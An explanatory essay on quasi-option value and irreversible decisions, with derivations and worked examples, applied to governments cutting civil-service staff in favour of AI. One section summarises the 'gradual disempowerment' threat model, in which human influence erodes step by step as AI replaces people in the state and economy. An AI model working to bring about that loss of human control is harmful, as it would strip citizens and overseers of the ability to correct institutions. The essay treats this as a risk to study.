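# Quasi-option value and acting before the capacity to act declines

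## What does it mean to act before the ability to act declines?

Quasi-option value is what a decision-maker gains from being able to use later information if they postpone an irreversible step. Economists formulated the concept in 1974 for nature conservation, where clearing a wild area is permanent and each passing year shows a little more about what the area was worth. The usual lesson is to wait, which assumes that whoever waits will still be able to act on what they learn. Some researchers fear that this assumption will fail for AI, and that people's ability to limit its role will shrink while they wait for evidence on whether to limit it.

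### A decision about civil servants

In October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would cut about 25,000 of a record 160,000 central government jobs and make wider use of AI. The savings should reach €3.5 billion a year from 2035 (The Straits Times, *Dutch government plans to cut 25,000 jobs in AI-led overhaul*, 2026). Police and defence are exempt. Most of the cuts fall on ministries, inspectorates and the agencies that carry out policy, where some departments could lose 45% or even 60% of their staff. The cabinet will present its plans for AI only in early 2027, so it set the number of job cuts before it had a plan for the technology meant to help replace the lost staff. Savings are also expected to come from fewer rules, shared desks, standard IT systems and the sale of surplus buildings (Stan, *Dutch government jobs*, 2026).

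In a programme like this, the minister responsible for inspecting food factories, for example, could limit the replacement of inspectors by software now, by keeping enough trained inspectors to do the work without it and requiring one of them to decide every serious case. That would cost money each year, and it may prove pointless, because the software may turn out to be better than the inspectors. Or the minister could let the replacement go ahead and look at the evidence in five years.

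The second course looks cheaper, but the inspectors will not remain available for five years. Some will retire and others will find work elsewhere, and few people will train for a job that is about to disappear. Those who stay will get out of practice. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, calls this "judgmental atrophy", in which people who hand difficult judgments to automated systems lose the ability to make them. If the evidence in year five is bad, the minister will need inspectors and may not find any.

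The minister would have lost capacity to act, meaning a society's ability to notice a harm, decide on a response and carry it out. Inspectors mostly help with noticing harms and carrying out responses, as do less visible parts of a government. The Dutch cabinet also wants far fewer of the roughly 400 policy evaluations it runs each year, according to Stan, and evaluations are one way a government finds out that a reform has gone wrong. In a letter to parliament, published on the parliamentary monitoring site 1848 as *Reactie op adviezen deskundige overheid* (2026), the cabinet wrote that a smaller government does not mean one with less of the core knowledge it needs. That promise is hard to judge yet. In a debate covered by Dagblad010 in *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk* (2026), the member of parliament Mohammed Mohandis was still asking what the government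 would stop doing once it had fewer staff.

A similar dispute in New Zealand was openly about timing. In May 2026 the finance minister, Nicola Willis, announced that 8,700 core public service roles would go by 2029. RNZ, in *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), reviewed the official papers behind the decision. Officials had warned that cutting the workforce to 55,000 could worsen the risks to performance and advised allowing more time, perhaps until 2031. The Public Service Commissioner, Brian Roche, backed the 2029 date and a "much [more] aggressive/targeted approach to AI". RNZ found little detailed modelling of the savings or of what the extra AI would cost.

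News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third ...* (2026) describes a proposal, made four days after the country's November election, to remove nearly 30% of the roles in the seven-month-old agency that leads the public sector's use of digital technology. The plan is not settled, since the country had a caretaker government after the election. Officials and the commissioner were in effect disagreeing about whether two extra years would bring any worthwhile benefit, a question that economics has tools to analyse.

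### The terms economists use

The first tool is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the inspection software has a 70% chance of working well and saving €100 million, and a 30% chance of failing and costing €150 million in recalls and illness. Its expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150, or €25 million. Because this is positive, a minister who had to make a final decision today would buy the software. A minister who could first find out whether the software works well would avoid the €150 million loss.

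Discounting counts a euro next year as worth less than a euro today, partly because today's euro could earn a return in the meantime. At an illustrative rate of 3% a year, the €3.5 billion that the Dutch government expects to save in 2035 is worth about €2.7 billion in 2026. Discounting also reduces the weight of distant harms, so it makes a reform look better when the savings come early and the damage, such as a slow loss of expertise, comes late.

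The net present value of taking a step now rather than never is its expected benefits minus its expected costs, discounted to today. The ordinary rule is to take the step if this value is positive, but that leaves out the possibility of taking it later. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, notes that postponing an irreversible step can be better even when its net present value is positive.

A step is irreversible if it can't be undone, or if undoing it would cost more than anyone would pay. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis and the environment, points out that a secondary forest may grow where farmers cleared a primary one, and may look much the same even though its ecology differs.

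Something similar seems to hold for civil servants. Marieke Blom, chief economist of the bank ING, observed in The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) that increased hiring had followed earlier cuts to the civil service. But Government Executive (2026) carried a warning that the expertise the US federal government lost in 2025 "will take decades to repair". That warning concerned a wave of staff departures unrelated to AI, but it is compatible with Blom's point, because a government can fill posts quickly but takes much longer to fill them with people who can recognize a dangerous factory.

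Sunk cost is spending or disruption that a decision-maker cannot recover if the decision proves wrong. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the example of a firm that can build a single-product factory but cannot recover the construction cost. Next year the product's price will rise or fall, then stay there. If the firm builds now, it gains a year of sales. If it waits, it gives up those sales but can drop the project if the price turns out to be low. If the firm could resell the factory at full cost, waiting would not protect it from any loss. In the inspectorate, severance payments, the software contract and the salaries of inspectors whom the minister kept on but turned out not to need are all sunk once paid.

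The last element is learning. According to the OECD chapter, delay gains nothing if more information cannot resolve the uncertainty. It also matters whether the information comes only from using the technology (learning by doing) or comes with time, whether or not anyone uses it (passive learning). The field originally assumed passive learning, which Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, called "independent learning".

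France offers examples of both passive and active learning. Its government has said it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants, but ministers can learn passively by watching what happens to Dutch inspectorates, without dismissing anyone themselves. They learned actively that an AI assistant cut the time French officials spent on writing tasks by about 12%, which they know only because they ran a ten-month trial, as The Straits Times reported.

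### Two steps that are hard to undo

In the standard example, which the OECD chapter sets out, a government can clear a forest for farming or preserve it. The government knows the value of the crops but not the value of the forest. If it preserves the forest now, it can still choose either course next year. Only clearing is irreversible, so "keep your options open" clearly means leaving the trees standing for now.

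The minister with the inspectorate faces two steps that are hard to undo. One is handing the function to AI, after which the staff and their skills disperse. The other is imposing restrictions, which also cause losses that cannot be recovered. Savings that a government forgoes in 2028 do not come back in 2033, and neither does the time people spend in a slower queue. The queues may well grow. The Straits Times describes a study in which Chris Schmitz of the Hertie School in Berlin and co-authors documented 84 cases in 11 countries of a surge in complaints, court claims and other requests that people had prepared with AI. An office that must answer all of these by hand will fall behind.

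Restrictions can also outlast their reasons. A rule that keeps human inspectors in their posts creates jobs and budgets, and the people who hold them have reason to defend the rule even after the evidence no longer supports it. The public sector's record gives this worry some support. The number of Dutch central government officials rose by 41% between 2018 and 2025, although successive cabinets had pledged to reduce it. In New Zealand, Roche told his minister that officials had tried before to find programmes they could stop, "with very limited success". Neither case concerns a restriction on AI, but both suggest that a government may struggle to remove posts it meant to keep only temporarily. Premature action is the mistake of making a costly intervention before evidence shows that it is needless or badly designed.

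The minister cannot decide what to do from the principle "keep your options open" alone. Someone worried about losing expertise will apply it by keeping the work in the inspectorate, while someone worried about rules that are never repealed will apply it by not regulating. The minister has no neutral course either, because doing nothing lets the handover continue and pausing the handover is itself a restriction.

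Climate policy has the same structure. Some people argue for postponing controls on emissions because the science is improving and money spent on controls can't be recovered, but the planet warms in the meantime. The OECD chapter identifies "two irreversibilities", the unrecoverable costs of action and the warming itself, and concludes that the analysis has to include both. Which should weigh more depends on how bad each mistake would be, what it would cost to undo, and how much anyone will learn by waiting.

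The case of AI adds one more quantity, the ability to act, which can decline while a government waits. A government that postpones climate policy faces a worse problem later, but in the standard analysis it can still cut emissions once it decides to. If it postpones a decision about AI in its own offices, the people who would have carried out that decision may have left by the time it is made. Acting before the ability to act declines means taking a step earlier than the evidence alone would justify, because the step may no longer work by the time the evidence is in.

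### Gradual disempowerment

A minister whose inspectorate has lost its experts can borrow some from another ministry or country, unless the same loss is happening everywhere. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. It requires only that companies, governments and individuals keep choosing the cheaper or better substitute for a person. The paper contrasts this with the more familiar scenario of a sudden takeover by AI systems, since it involves no plot by the machines and no abrupt jump in their ability.

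Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can question or refuse orders. A state that can live on oil revenue instead of taxes has less reason to listen to its citizens. If AI came to do most of the work and administration, Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure to weaken in ordinary democracies, even if elections went on as before. They also expect losses in one area to spread to others, for instance when firms that profit from automation use the money to shape policy.

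In one of their mechanisms, which they call anticipatory disinvestment, firms and individuals stop investing in a human skill once they expect machines to take it over, sometimes well before machines can do it. The capacity to act could then decline before the handover itself.

In this argument, the end state is an effectively irreversible loss of human influence. The argument is based on incentives and does not measure how far the process has gone. An elected cabinet proposed the Dutch cuts and has to defend them in parliament, and a later cabinet could hire again. Such cuts are the kind of step the argument is about, but they do not show that it is right.

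### Where the method comes from

The method for valuing such choices is much older than the worry about AI. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed it for land that a developer could build on but never restore. They found that preservation deserves some extra weight when more information is expected, even if the decision-maker cares only about expected value and not about risk. The economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year.

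Economists studying business investment developed a related idea separately, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought it to a wide audience in their book *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). In 1997 Fisher, Arrow's co-author, argued that the two theories were formally equivalent, so environmental economists could draw on the larger body of work on investment, including the pricing of financial options. Traeger later showed how the two measures differ. Quasi-option value measures the value of learning once a decision-maker has postponed, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value measures the net value of postponing. Connecting the two fields also made it clear that the method has no built-in preference for conservation. It puts a value on delaying whichever step is hard to undo, which could be clearing a forest, building a factory or passing a law.

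## What is quasi-option value, and how is it calculated?

The inspection software in the minister's example had a 70% chance of saving €100 million and a 30% chance of costing €150 million, so its expected value was €25 million. If watching other countries for five years would show whether the software works, the minister could wait and buy it only if it does. That plan is worth 0.7 × €100 million, or €70 million. Waiting without learning anything would leave the minister with the same gamble as today, worth €25 million. The quasi-option value, before discounting, is the €45 million difference, which comes entirely from avoiding the 30% chance of losing €150 million.

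### The two-period model

Economists usually illustrate the idea with land development. Arrow and Fisher described their result in 1974 as a reduction in the net benefits of development, and Henry called a similar reduction the "irreversibility effect" (Graham-Tomasi, 1985, *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*). Michael Hanemann later rewrote the model in clearer notation, which he and Fisher use in *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989).

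A government owns a tract of wild land and decides in each of two periods whether to preserve or develop it. Land developed in the first period stays developed. The government knows what preservation and development are worth in the first period but not in the second. It will learn the second-period values by the start of that period, whatever it did in the first. Fisher and Hanemann defend this last assumption by pointing out that people discover the value of an unknown plant species through research on the plant, which does not require clearing its habitat.

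Write B₁(0) for the first-period benefit of preserving and B₁(1) for that of developing. The second-period benefits, already discounted to today, are B₂(0, θ) for preserved land and B₂(1, θ) for developed land, where θ stands for whatever is still unknown. E means expected value. If the government develops now, it can expect

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

Learning makes no difference to this sum, because nothing remains to decide. If the government preserves the land and will learn more before it chooses again, it can expect

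B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

If it preserves the land but will learn nothing, it has to pick the second-period use on today's knowledge, and can expect

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Quasi-option value is the difference between the last two sums. The first-period benefit cancels, which leaves

QOV = E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}] − max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

Quasi-option value is the expected maximum minus the maximum of the expectations. The first term is the average value of making the best choice in each case, and the second is the highest average value that any single choice gives across all cases.

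In the OECD chapter's forest example, preserving the forest in both periods is worth 320 if it turns out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if it does not. Preserving it now and clearing it next year is worth 140 either way. Suppose the two cases are equally likely. A government that must commit in advance will preserve the forest in both periods, because that is worth 190 on average, compared with 140 for clearing it next year. A government that learns first will preserve the forest in the good case, for 320, and clear it in the bad case, for 140, an average of 230. The quasi-option value is 230 − 190, or 40.

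### Why it is never negative

Someone who receives information can always ignore it and carry on as planned, so free information cannot make the expected result worse. The formal version of this argument is Jensen's inequality, which applies to convex functions, whose graphs bend upwards like a bowl or a V. The average of such a function's values is at least as large as its value at the average. "The larger of two numbers" is a convex function. In the forest example, the larger of the forest's value and 140 is 320 in one case and 140 in the other, which averages 230. At the forest's average value of 190, it is only 190.

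If the same course is best whatever the government learns, the two sides are equal and quasi-option value is zero, even when there is a great deal of uncertainty. For example, if the forest were worth 150 in its bad case instead of 60, the government would preserve it in both cases and would gain nothing from finding out which case it was in.

This derivation does not depend on risk aversion, the willingness to give up some expected value for more certainty. A government that values a sure 190 and an even chance of 320 or 60 equally still gains 40 by learning first. This is one reason the idea spread beyond conservation, since it applies even to a large company or state that can spread its risks and has no reason to be risk-averse.

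Quasi-option value can also be calculated with a shortcut. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) translates the model into the terms of financial options and finds that quasi-option value equals the expected gain from being able to switch from preserving to clearing, or from being able to switch the opposite way, whichever is smaller. For the forest, clearing beats preserving by 80 in the bad case, and preserving beats clearing by 180 in the good case. At even odds, the expected gains are 40 and 90, so the quasi-option value is 40, which is the expected gain from being able to abandon the plan that looked best beforehand.

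Learning is therefore worth most when the two courses look about equally good in advance. As one comes to look clearly better, new information is less likely to change the decision, and quasi-option value falls towards zero.

### When to take the step now

Waiting can be the wrong choice even when quasi-option value is positive, because waiting also has drawbacks. Traeger weighs the two by valuing the same project under three assumptions. First, the project is available now or never, and taking it is worth its net present value. Second, it can also start next period, but nobody will know more by then. The amount this adds to the value of not starting today is the simple option value. Third, the decision-maker will know more by next period, which adds the quasi-option value.

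Compared with never taking the step, then, taking it now is worth the net present value, and postponing it is worth the sum of the other two. The rule is to take the step now only if

net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

Traeger illustrates this with two small projects, each of which costs 1 at the start and has an even chance of success. A project started in the second period has the same costs and payoffs, but one period later, so Traeger multiplies them by a discount factor, β, which is the value today of one unit received next period. With one-year periods and an interest rate of 3% a year, β is about 0.97.

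In the first project, success pays 2 and failure pays 0, at even odds. The expected payoff of 1 equals the cost, so the net present value is 0. Starting later without learning anything is also worth 0, so there is no simple option value. But a decision-maker who waits and learns will go ahead only in the good case, for a profit of 1. Allowing for the odds and discounting, that is worth β/2, which is the quasi-option value. The decision-maker would have been indifferent under the ordinary rule, but the chance to learn makes waiting better.

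If success yields only 1.5, the net present value falls to −0.25 and the project fails even the ordinary rule today. Quasi-option value is still β/4, so it is better to turn the project down for now and reconsider it next period than to reject it for good.

The second project pays 4 or 0, so starting it now has a positive net present value of 1. Starting it next period without learning would be worth β, the same profit one period later. With learning, the decision-maker earns 3 in the good case and nothing in the bad one, which is worth 1.5β today. Subtracting the simple option value of β leaves a quasi-option value of 0.5β. This is the same as for the first project, because in both projects learning lets the decision-maker avoid wasting the cost of 1. Waiting is better than starting now if 1.5β is greater than 1, so the discount factor must exceed two thirds.

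This condition is easy to meet. At 3% a year, β stays above two thirds for nearly 14 years, so waiting would be worthwhile even if the answer took that long to arrive. At 10% a year, the limit is a little over four years.

The quasi-option value should be compared here with the loss from delay, not with the project's full net present value. If β is 0.9, a project worth 1 now is worth 0.9 if postponed by one period, so the loss from delay is 0.1. The quasi-option value is 0.45, which is less than the project's net present value but more than four times the loss from delay.

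With the same 3% rate and a wait of five years, the minister's software has a quasi-option value of about €39 million and a simple option value of about €22 million. Together they far exceed the €25 million from buying now, so the minister should wait, as long as the inspectors are still there in year five.

If β is only 0.5, the second project should start at once, because 0.75 is less than 1. Its quasi-option value is still 0.25. Fisher and Hanemann explain this by calling quasi-option value a conditional value of information, which measures what the information would be worth to someone who had kept the choice open. For someone who does best by starting now, the actual value of the information is zero, because it arrives after the money is spent.

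The economist A. Myrick Freeman argued in 1984 that quasi-option value could be negative. In a 1985 note on misconceptions about the concept, Fisher and Hanemann attributed the disagreement to a confusion between quasi-option value and the net benefit of preserving, which includes the cost of delay and can be negative. They also quoted Arrow and Fisher's original warning that a step should not be ruled out just because it is irreversible. Irreversibility lowers the benefits of the step, and the decision-maker then weighs them against the costs as usual.

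All these examples are all-or-nothing choices, but a government can often clear part of a forest. For such cases, Graham-Tomasi separates the total gain from learning from what he calls a quasi-option tax, a notional charge on each hectare cleared that leads a developer who ignores learning to clear the right amount. If a hectare will be worth 10 as farmland next year, while as forest it has a 20% chance of being worth 30 and will otherwise be worth 2, its expected value as forest is 7.6, so this developer would clear it without the tax. There is a 20% chance of regretting that choice by 20, so the tax is 0.2 × 20 = 4, before discounting. If each further hectare of farmland is worth less than the last, the right tax is the expected regret over the last hectare cleared, and it no longer equals the total gain from learning. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*,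 likewise found that some conclusions from the all-or-nothing model need modifying when any amount of development is possible.

### Dixit and Pindyck's option value

Business economists use a different measure, Dixit and Pindyck's option value, for the same decision. It is the best result available to a firm that can invest now or later, and can learn in the meantime, minus the best result available to a firm that must invest now or never. This difference is the whole net gain from being able to postpone, and it is zero if postponing would not help.

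Fisher's factory example is originally theirs, and its numbers show how the two measures differ. The factory costs 1,600 and makes one item a year forever. The item sells for 200 today, and from next year on it will sell for either 300 or 100, with equal odds. The interest rate is 10%. The conference paper on the finance framework works through the example as follows, with figures rounded to whole numbers.

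Building now has a net present value of 600. Committing today to build next year, without learning the price first, is worth 545. Waiting to see the price and building only if it rises is worth 773. The owner should wait, since 773 is more than 600. Quasi-option value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of waiting without it, which is 227. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the difference between the value of waiting with learning and the value of the best now-or-never choice, which is to build. That difference is 173.

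Fisher used the notation of the conservation model to write out both results that Dixit and Pindyck compare, then cancelled their shared terms to argue that the two measures were equivalent. But the terms cancel only if the owner would wait in the first period even without expecting to learn. The owner of this factory would not wait, because investing immediately is worth 600 and waiting without learning is worth 545.

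Mensink and Requate (2003), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out the flaw in the proof. They split Dixit and Pindyck's value into quasi-option value and a "pure postponement value", which is what the owner gains or loses from starting later without learning anything. For the factory, this is a loss of 55, which accounts for the gap between the two measures. According to the 2015 conference paper, Fisher conceded in a published reply that the two measures are equal only in special cases.

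Aslaksen and Synnestvedt (2004), in *Are the Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry-Hanemann Option Values Equivalent?*, observed that Mensink and Requate's correction considered only projects that the investor would start at once without the prospect of learning more. If the investor would wait even without that prospect, and waiting is worth no more than dropping the project, the two measures do coincide. Traeger's first project meets this condition. Traeger then derived a formula that covers every case, including those where waiting is a mistake and Dixit and Pindyck's value is zero.

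| Project | Net present value | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Dixit and Pindyck's value | Better course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, pays 1.5 or 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25β | 0.25β | Wait |
| Costs 1, pays 2 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5β | 0.5β | Wait |
| Costs 1, pays 4 or 0 | 1 | β | 0.5β | 1.5β − 1, or 0 if that is negative | Wait if β is above two thirds |
| Factory | 600 | 545 | 227 | 173 | Wait |

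The conference paper concludes that quasi-option value is of limited use in practice, because people must add the simple option value to it before they can use it to make a decision. Quasi-option value also does not change with what the owner gives up by waiting. If the factory's first year of sales brought in 100 more, Dixit and Pindyck's value would fall from 173 to 73, while quasi-option value would stay at 227.

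Both criticisms are fair, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure is quicker for a simple choice between now and later. Traeger agrees that it is the more direct rule but thinks that quasi-option value, used alongside simple option value, is more informative about the trade-off. Quasi-option value isolates the part of the gain that depends on learning, which a single combined figure would hide. If a government cancels the research it would have used to find out what a forest is worth, quasi-option value drops to zero, but the option to clear the forest later is worth as much as before.

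Sources use the term for different quantities. The OECD chapter, for example, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment, either developing now or preserving forever. When waiting is the best choice, this equals Dixit and Pindyck's measure.

### An older "option value"

Quasi-option value is called "quasi" because "option value" already referred to another idea. The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced "option value" in 1964 for the extra amount people might pay to keep something available when they are unsure whether they will want it. Later researchers traced this amount to risk aversion (Graham-Tomasi, 1993, *Quasi-Option Value*).

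Someone who has a 20% chance of visiting a national park next year, and would value the visit at €50 more than it costs, has an expected benefit of €10. If this person would pay €12 today for a guarantee that the park will be open, their option value in Weisbrod's sense is the extra €2. They learn nothing before they pay, and no one has to take an irreversible step. Unlike quasi-option value, this option value can be negative. The two concepts have little in common apart from uncertainty about the future, but they are easy to confuse because many authors, including Fisher, shorten "quasi-option value" to "option value".

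### Estimates from conservation

Calculating quasi-option value for a real place requires the probabilities and payoffs of every course of action, and an analyst who has those can solve the decision directly. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) accept Freeman's point that quasi-option value is a result of a proper decision analysis, not an input to it. Quasi-option value corrects for the shortcut of replacing uncertain future benefits with their averages. An analyst who has already allowed for learning and then adds quasi-option value to the forest's other benefits, such as timber and tourism, counts it twice.

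Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper gives a worked estimate for a remote part of the Sierra de Manantlán, in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Researchers there had found a wild relative of corn that grows back every year and is immune to several major corn viruses. If breeders could use it to produce a perennial crop, corn might become cheaper to grow. If someone had already cleared the area for farming, the plant would have been lost.

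They began with a simplified model of the supply and demand for corn in the United States. They assumed that, in the best case, the new crop would lower the price at which farmers start to supply corn from $1.97 to $1.25 a bushel, a gain to consumers and producers of $6.82 billion. They put the chance of any gain at 25%. They assumed that development had a maximum benefit of $7 billion and a 90% chance of some benefit. The expected future benefits were then $3.111 billion from development and $0.763 billion from preservation.

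On those averages, development was much better than preservation. But there was some chance that the plant would prove more valuable than the farmland, and being able to find out first was worth $328 million. Development should therefore go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the possibility of learning would have cleared the land for any immediate advantage.

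The estimate is partly hypothetical because, although the corn market is real, the probabilities and the value of development are assumptions. A different guess about the plant's chances would change the answer. Fisher and Hanemann also admit to "cheating", because the plant's discovery had already resolved part of the uncertainty, and they suggest reading the figure as the option value in 1976, the year before the discovery. Still, the example shows that quasi-option value can be large even when one course looks four times as good as the other.

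Estimates from more detailed models suggest that learning matters but is seldom the most important factor. In *Forest Conservation in Costa Rica*, Bulte, van Soest and colleagues calculated how much primary rainforest the country should keep when the future benefits of keeping it are uncertain but rising. The uncertainty substantially strengthened the case for conservation, but the OECD chapter reports that it mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values correctly, such as the forest's benefits to people in other countries.

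Albers, Fisher and Hanemann (1995), in *Valuation and Management of Tropical Forests*, added an intermediate land use between preservation and development, such as planting crops among the trees. In their model, preserved land can move to either of the other uses, land in the intermediate use can stay as it is or be fully developed, and developed land can never change back. They applied the model to a forest in Thailand and found realistic ranges of benefits in which a manager who allows for learning preserves more land than one who relies on averages.

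Another approach is to ask people. Fisher and Hanemann proposed asking a planner how much they would pay, if they had not yet developed the land, for information arriving before the next decision. The OECD chapter describes a survey at Clear Lake in Iowa, in which 158 members of the public answered a related question about improving the lake's water. The survey estimated how much compensation people would need for acting now instead of taking another year to learn what the improvement was worth to them. This compensation was more than 75% of what they were willing to pay on average for the improvement. The sample was small, but in this case the value of learning counted against acting quickly to protect the environment.

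## When does expecting to learn more call for more caution now?

In the forest example, expecting to learn more is a reason to keep the trees, because the government can use what it learns only if it still has them. This is the irreversibility effect, in which expecting to learn more strengthens the case for avoiding irreversible steps today. Arrow, Fisher and Henry found this effect in models where today's choice affects the future only by narrowing later options.

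Many harms do not fit that description. A factory that releases a long-lasting pollutant this year can still choose how much to release next year, but the damage will depend on the two years' total. When today's exposure adds to later damage in this way, expecting to learn more can be a reason for less caution now.

### Epstein's condition

The forest example compares perfect information with none, but most research only changes how likely each outcome seems. In 1951, the statistician David Blackwell proposed a way to rank sources of partial information. One source is more informative than another if every decision-maker would do at least as well using the first, whatever their goals and options.

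Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that a forest holds a valuable plant. A survey that is right 90% of the time will leave it either 90% or 10% sure that the plant is there, while one that is right 70% of the time will leave it 70% or 30% sure. Both pairs average 50%, because the government cannot know in advance whether a survey will raise or lower its estimate. The more accurate survey spreads the government's possible later beliefs more widely around that average.

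Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, used this definition to work out how better information changes today's decision. Let a be the size of today's step, b the later decision, θ the unknown, and p the decision-maker's beliefs about θ when choosing b. U is the total payoff. The best result that the decision-maker can then expect is

J(a, p) = max over b of Eₚ[U(a, b, θ)].

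Write Jₐ for the slope of J with respect to a, which is what a slightly larger step today adds to that result. Epstein's condition concerns how this slope varies with beliefs:

- If Jₐ is concave in p (its graph bends downwards), better information makes the best step today smaller or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₐ is convex in p, better information makes the best step larger or leaves it unchanged.
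- If it is neither, the direction depends on the details of the case.

This again follows from Jensen's inequality. The decision-maker enlarges today's step until the average of Jₐ over the beliefs they might later hold falls to zero. Better information spreads those beliefs out, which lowers the average because Jₐ is concave in them, so the decision-maker takes a smaller step.

One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways in either of two periods but can never turn a highway back into a farm. Leaving a little more farmland today has a later benefit only if the planner, after learning more, wants to keep all that remains. The value of that extra farmland is the larger of zero and a quantity that is linear in the planner's beliefs, so it is convex in those beliefs. Expecting better information therefore leads the planner to leave more farmland today, and the 1974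 result still holds when the planner can pave part of the land and learns only part of the truth.

But a study has no effect on how much to pave today if it only distinguishes between two cases in which the planner would keep all the remaining farmland.

### Harm that builds up

In a 1997 model of climate change, the economists Alistair and David Ulph studied a pollutant that accumulates. *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of this literature by Courbage, Rey and Treich, reports their finding that better information can lead to higher emissions in the first period, in particular when the benefit and damage functions are quadratic.

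An invented example shows why. A country emits a units this year and b units next year. The benefits are a − a²/2 and b − b²/2, so it would emit 1 unit each year if emissions were harmless. Total emissions cause damage of θ(a + b)²/2 next year, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 2.

If the country will learn nothing, it plans for the average θ of 1 and does best to emit 1/3 in each year. If it will learn θ before choosing b, it does best to emit 1/2 this year, then 1 next year if the pollutant is harmless and nothing if it is harmful. The prospect of learning raises this year's emissions by half.

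The prospect of better evidence makes the best limit on emissions looser here because the country can respond to what it learns. If the pollutant proves harmful, the country will cut next year's emissions to make up for this year's, so an extra unit today does less harm on average than it would under a fixed plan. Accumulating harm can still justify strict limits, and even with learning the country emits only half of what it would if the pollutant were harmless.

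Clearing the forest reduces the value of information from 40 to zero. In the pollution example, the value of information is (1 + a)²/12, which rises with this year's emissions because a country with more pollution already in place gains more from knowing whether to stop. A decision-maker who expects to learn adds the value of information to the value each option would have without learning, and so leans towards the option that makes information more valuable. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2005) states this as a sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect, namely that information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility.

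More flexibility can make information less valuable. A hiker with a large rucksack can pack for both sun and rain, and so gains less from a weather forecast than one who has room for only a coat or a hat. Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, constructed a mathematical example in which later benefits rise, fall and rise again. Over part of the range, extra flexibility allowed a choice that did well in both possible cases, so information mattered less. They concluded that the irreversibility effect required total benefits with a single peak.

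### Prudence against risk aversion

The examples so far assume a decision-maker who cares only about expected value. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked what happens when people also dislike risk. They wanted to find an economic basis for the precautionary principle, which the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment had put into international law. Under that principle, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage.

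In their model, people consume a free good that may turn out to be toxic, as asbestos did. They consume c₁ in the first period, and a fraction δ of it remains harmful in the second. Researchers then report on the damage per unit, θ, and people choose c₂. The damage reduces what they can enjoy in the second period, so their total utility is

u(c₁) + v(c₂ − θ(δc₁ + c₂)).

Gollier and colleagues compare two economies that face the same risk today, but only one expects research results. The economy expecting results has a reason to "learn then act", because waiting lets it match its sacrifices to the true severity of the problem. It also has a reason to "act then learn", because if it waits, it will carry a larger toxic stock into the second period and will have to make sharper cuts if the news is bad.

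Which reason is stronger depends on two properties of v, absolute risk aversion and absolute prudence. The slope of v, v′, is the extra utility from a little more consumption. Absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, measures how quickly that slope falls and so how much a person dislikes a gamble. Absolute prudence, P = −v‴/v″, measures how much more a person will save when the future becomes riskier and they can't avoid the risk.

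Better information improves the future on average, so people worry less about it and consume more today. The strength of this wealth effect depends on risk aversion, A. Better information also makes future consumption harder to predict today, because people will react more strongly to more decisive news. Prudent people respond by consuming less now, and the strength of this precautionary effect depends on prudence, P. Gollier and colleagues found that better information reliably leads to earlier prevention only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion (P > 2A).

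This condition is enough if the risk is small, if it has only two possible outcomes, or if v belongs to the family with hyperbolic absolute risk aversion (HARA), which includes most of the utility functions economists use. In this family, risk tolerance, 1/A, is a linear function of consumption with slope 1/γ. The ratio P/A is then 1 + 1/γ, which exceeds 2 exactly when the curvature parameter γ is between 0 and 1. For any v outside the family, better information lowers consumption today in some cases and raises it in others.

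The table shows the logarithm, which lies on the boundary, and one function from each side. The third column gives the certain amount that a person with that utility function would consider as good as an even chance of 100 or 400.

| Utility function | γ | Certain amount | P/A | Effect of better information on consumption today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √c | 0.5 | 225 | 3 | Lower |
| log c | 1 | 200 | 2 | None |
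| −1/c | 2 | 160 | 1.5 | Higher |

People who mind risk less become more careful today when they expect to learn more. Those with the utility function −1/c dislike risk so much that they value information mainly for the relief it gives them about the future, so they consume more now.

These results assume that people can undo past consumption. Gollier and colleagues then ruled that out by requiring c₂ to be at least zero, so that nobody can remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. If P > 2A, the irreversibility adds to the case for caution. In their simulation with γ = 0.5, first-period consumption falls from 10 to less than 2 as the research improves from useless to a report that shifts even odds to 70:30. With logarithmic utility, research makes no difference until it is good enough that bad news would make people want to remove some of the stock. Beyond that point, better research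 lowers consumption today, purely because of the irreversibility.

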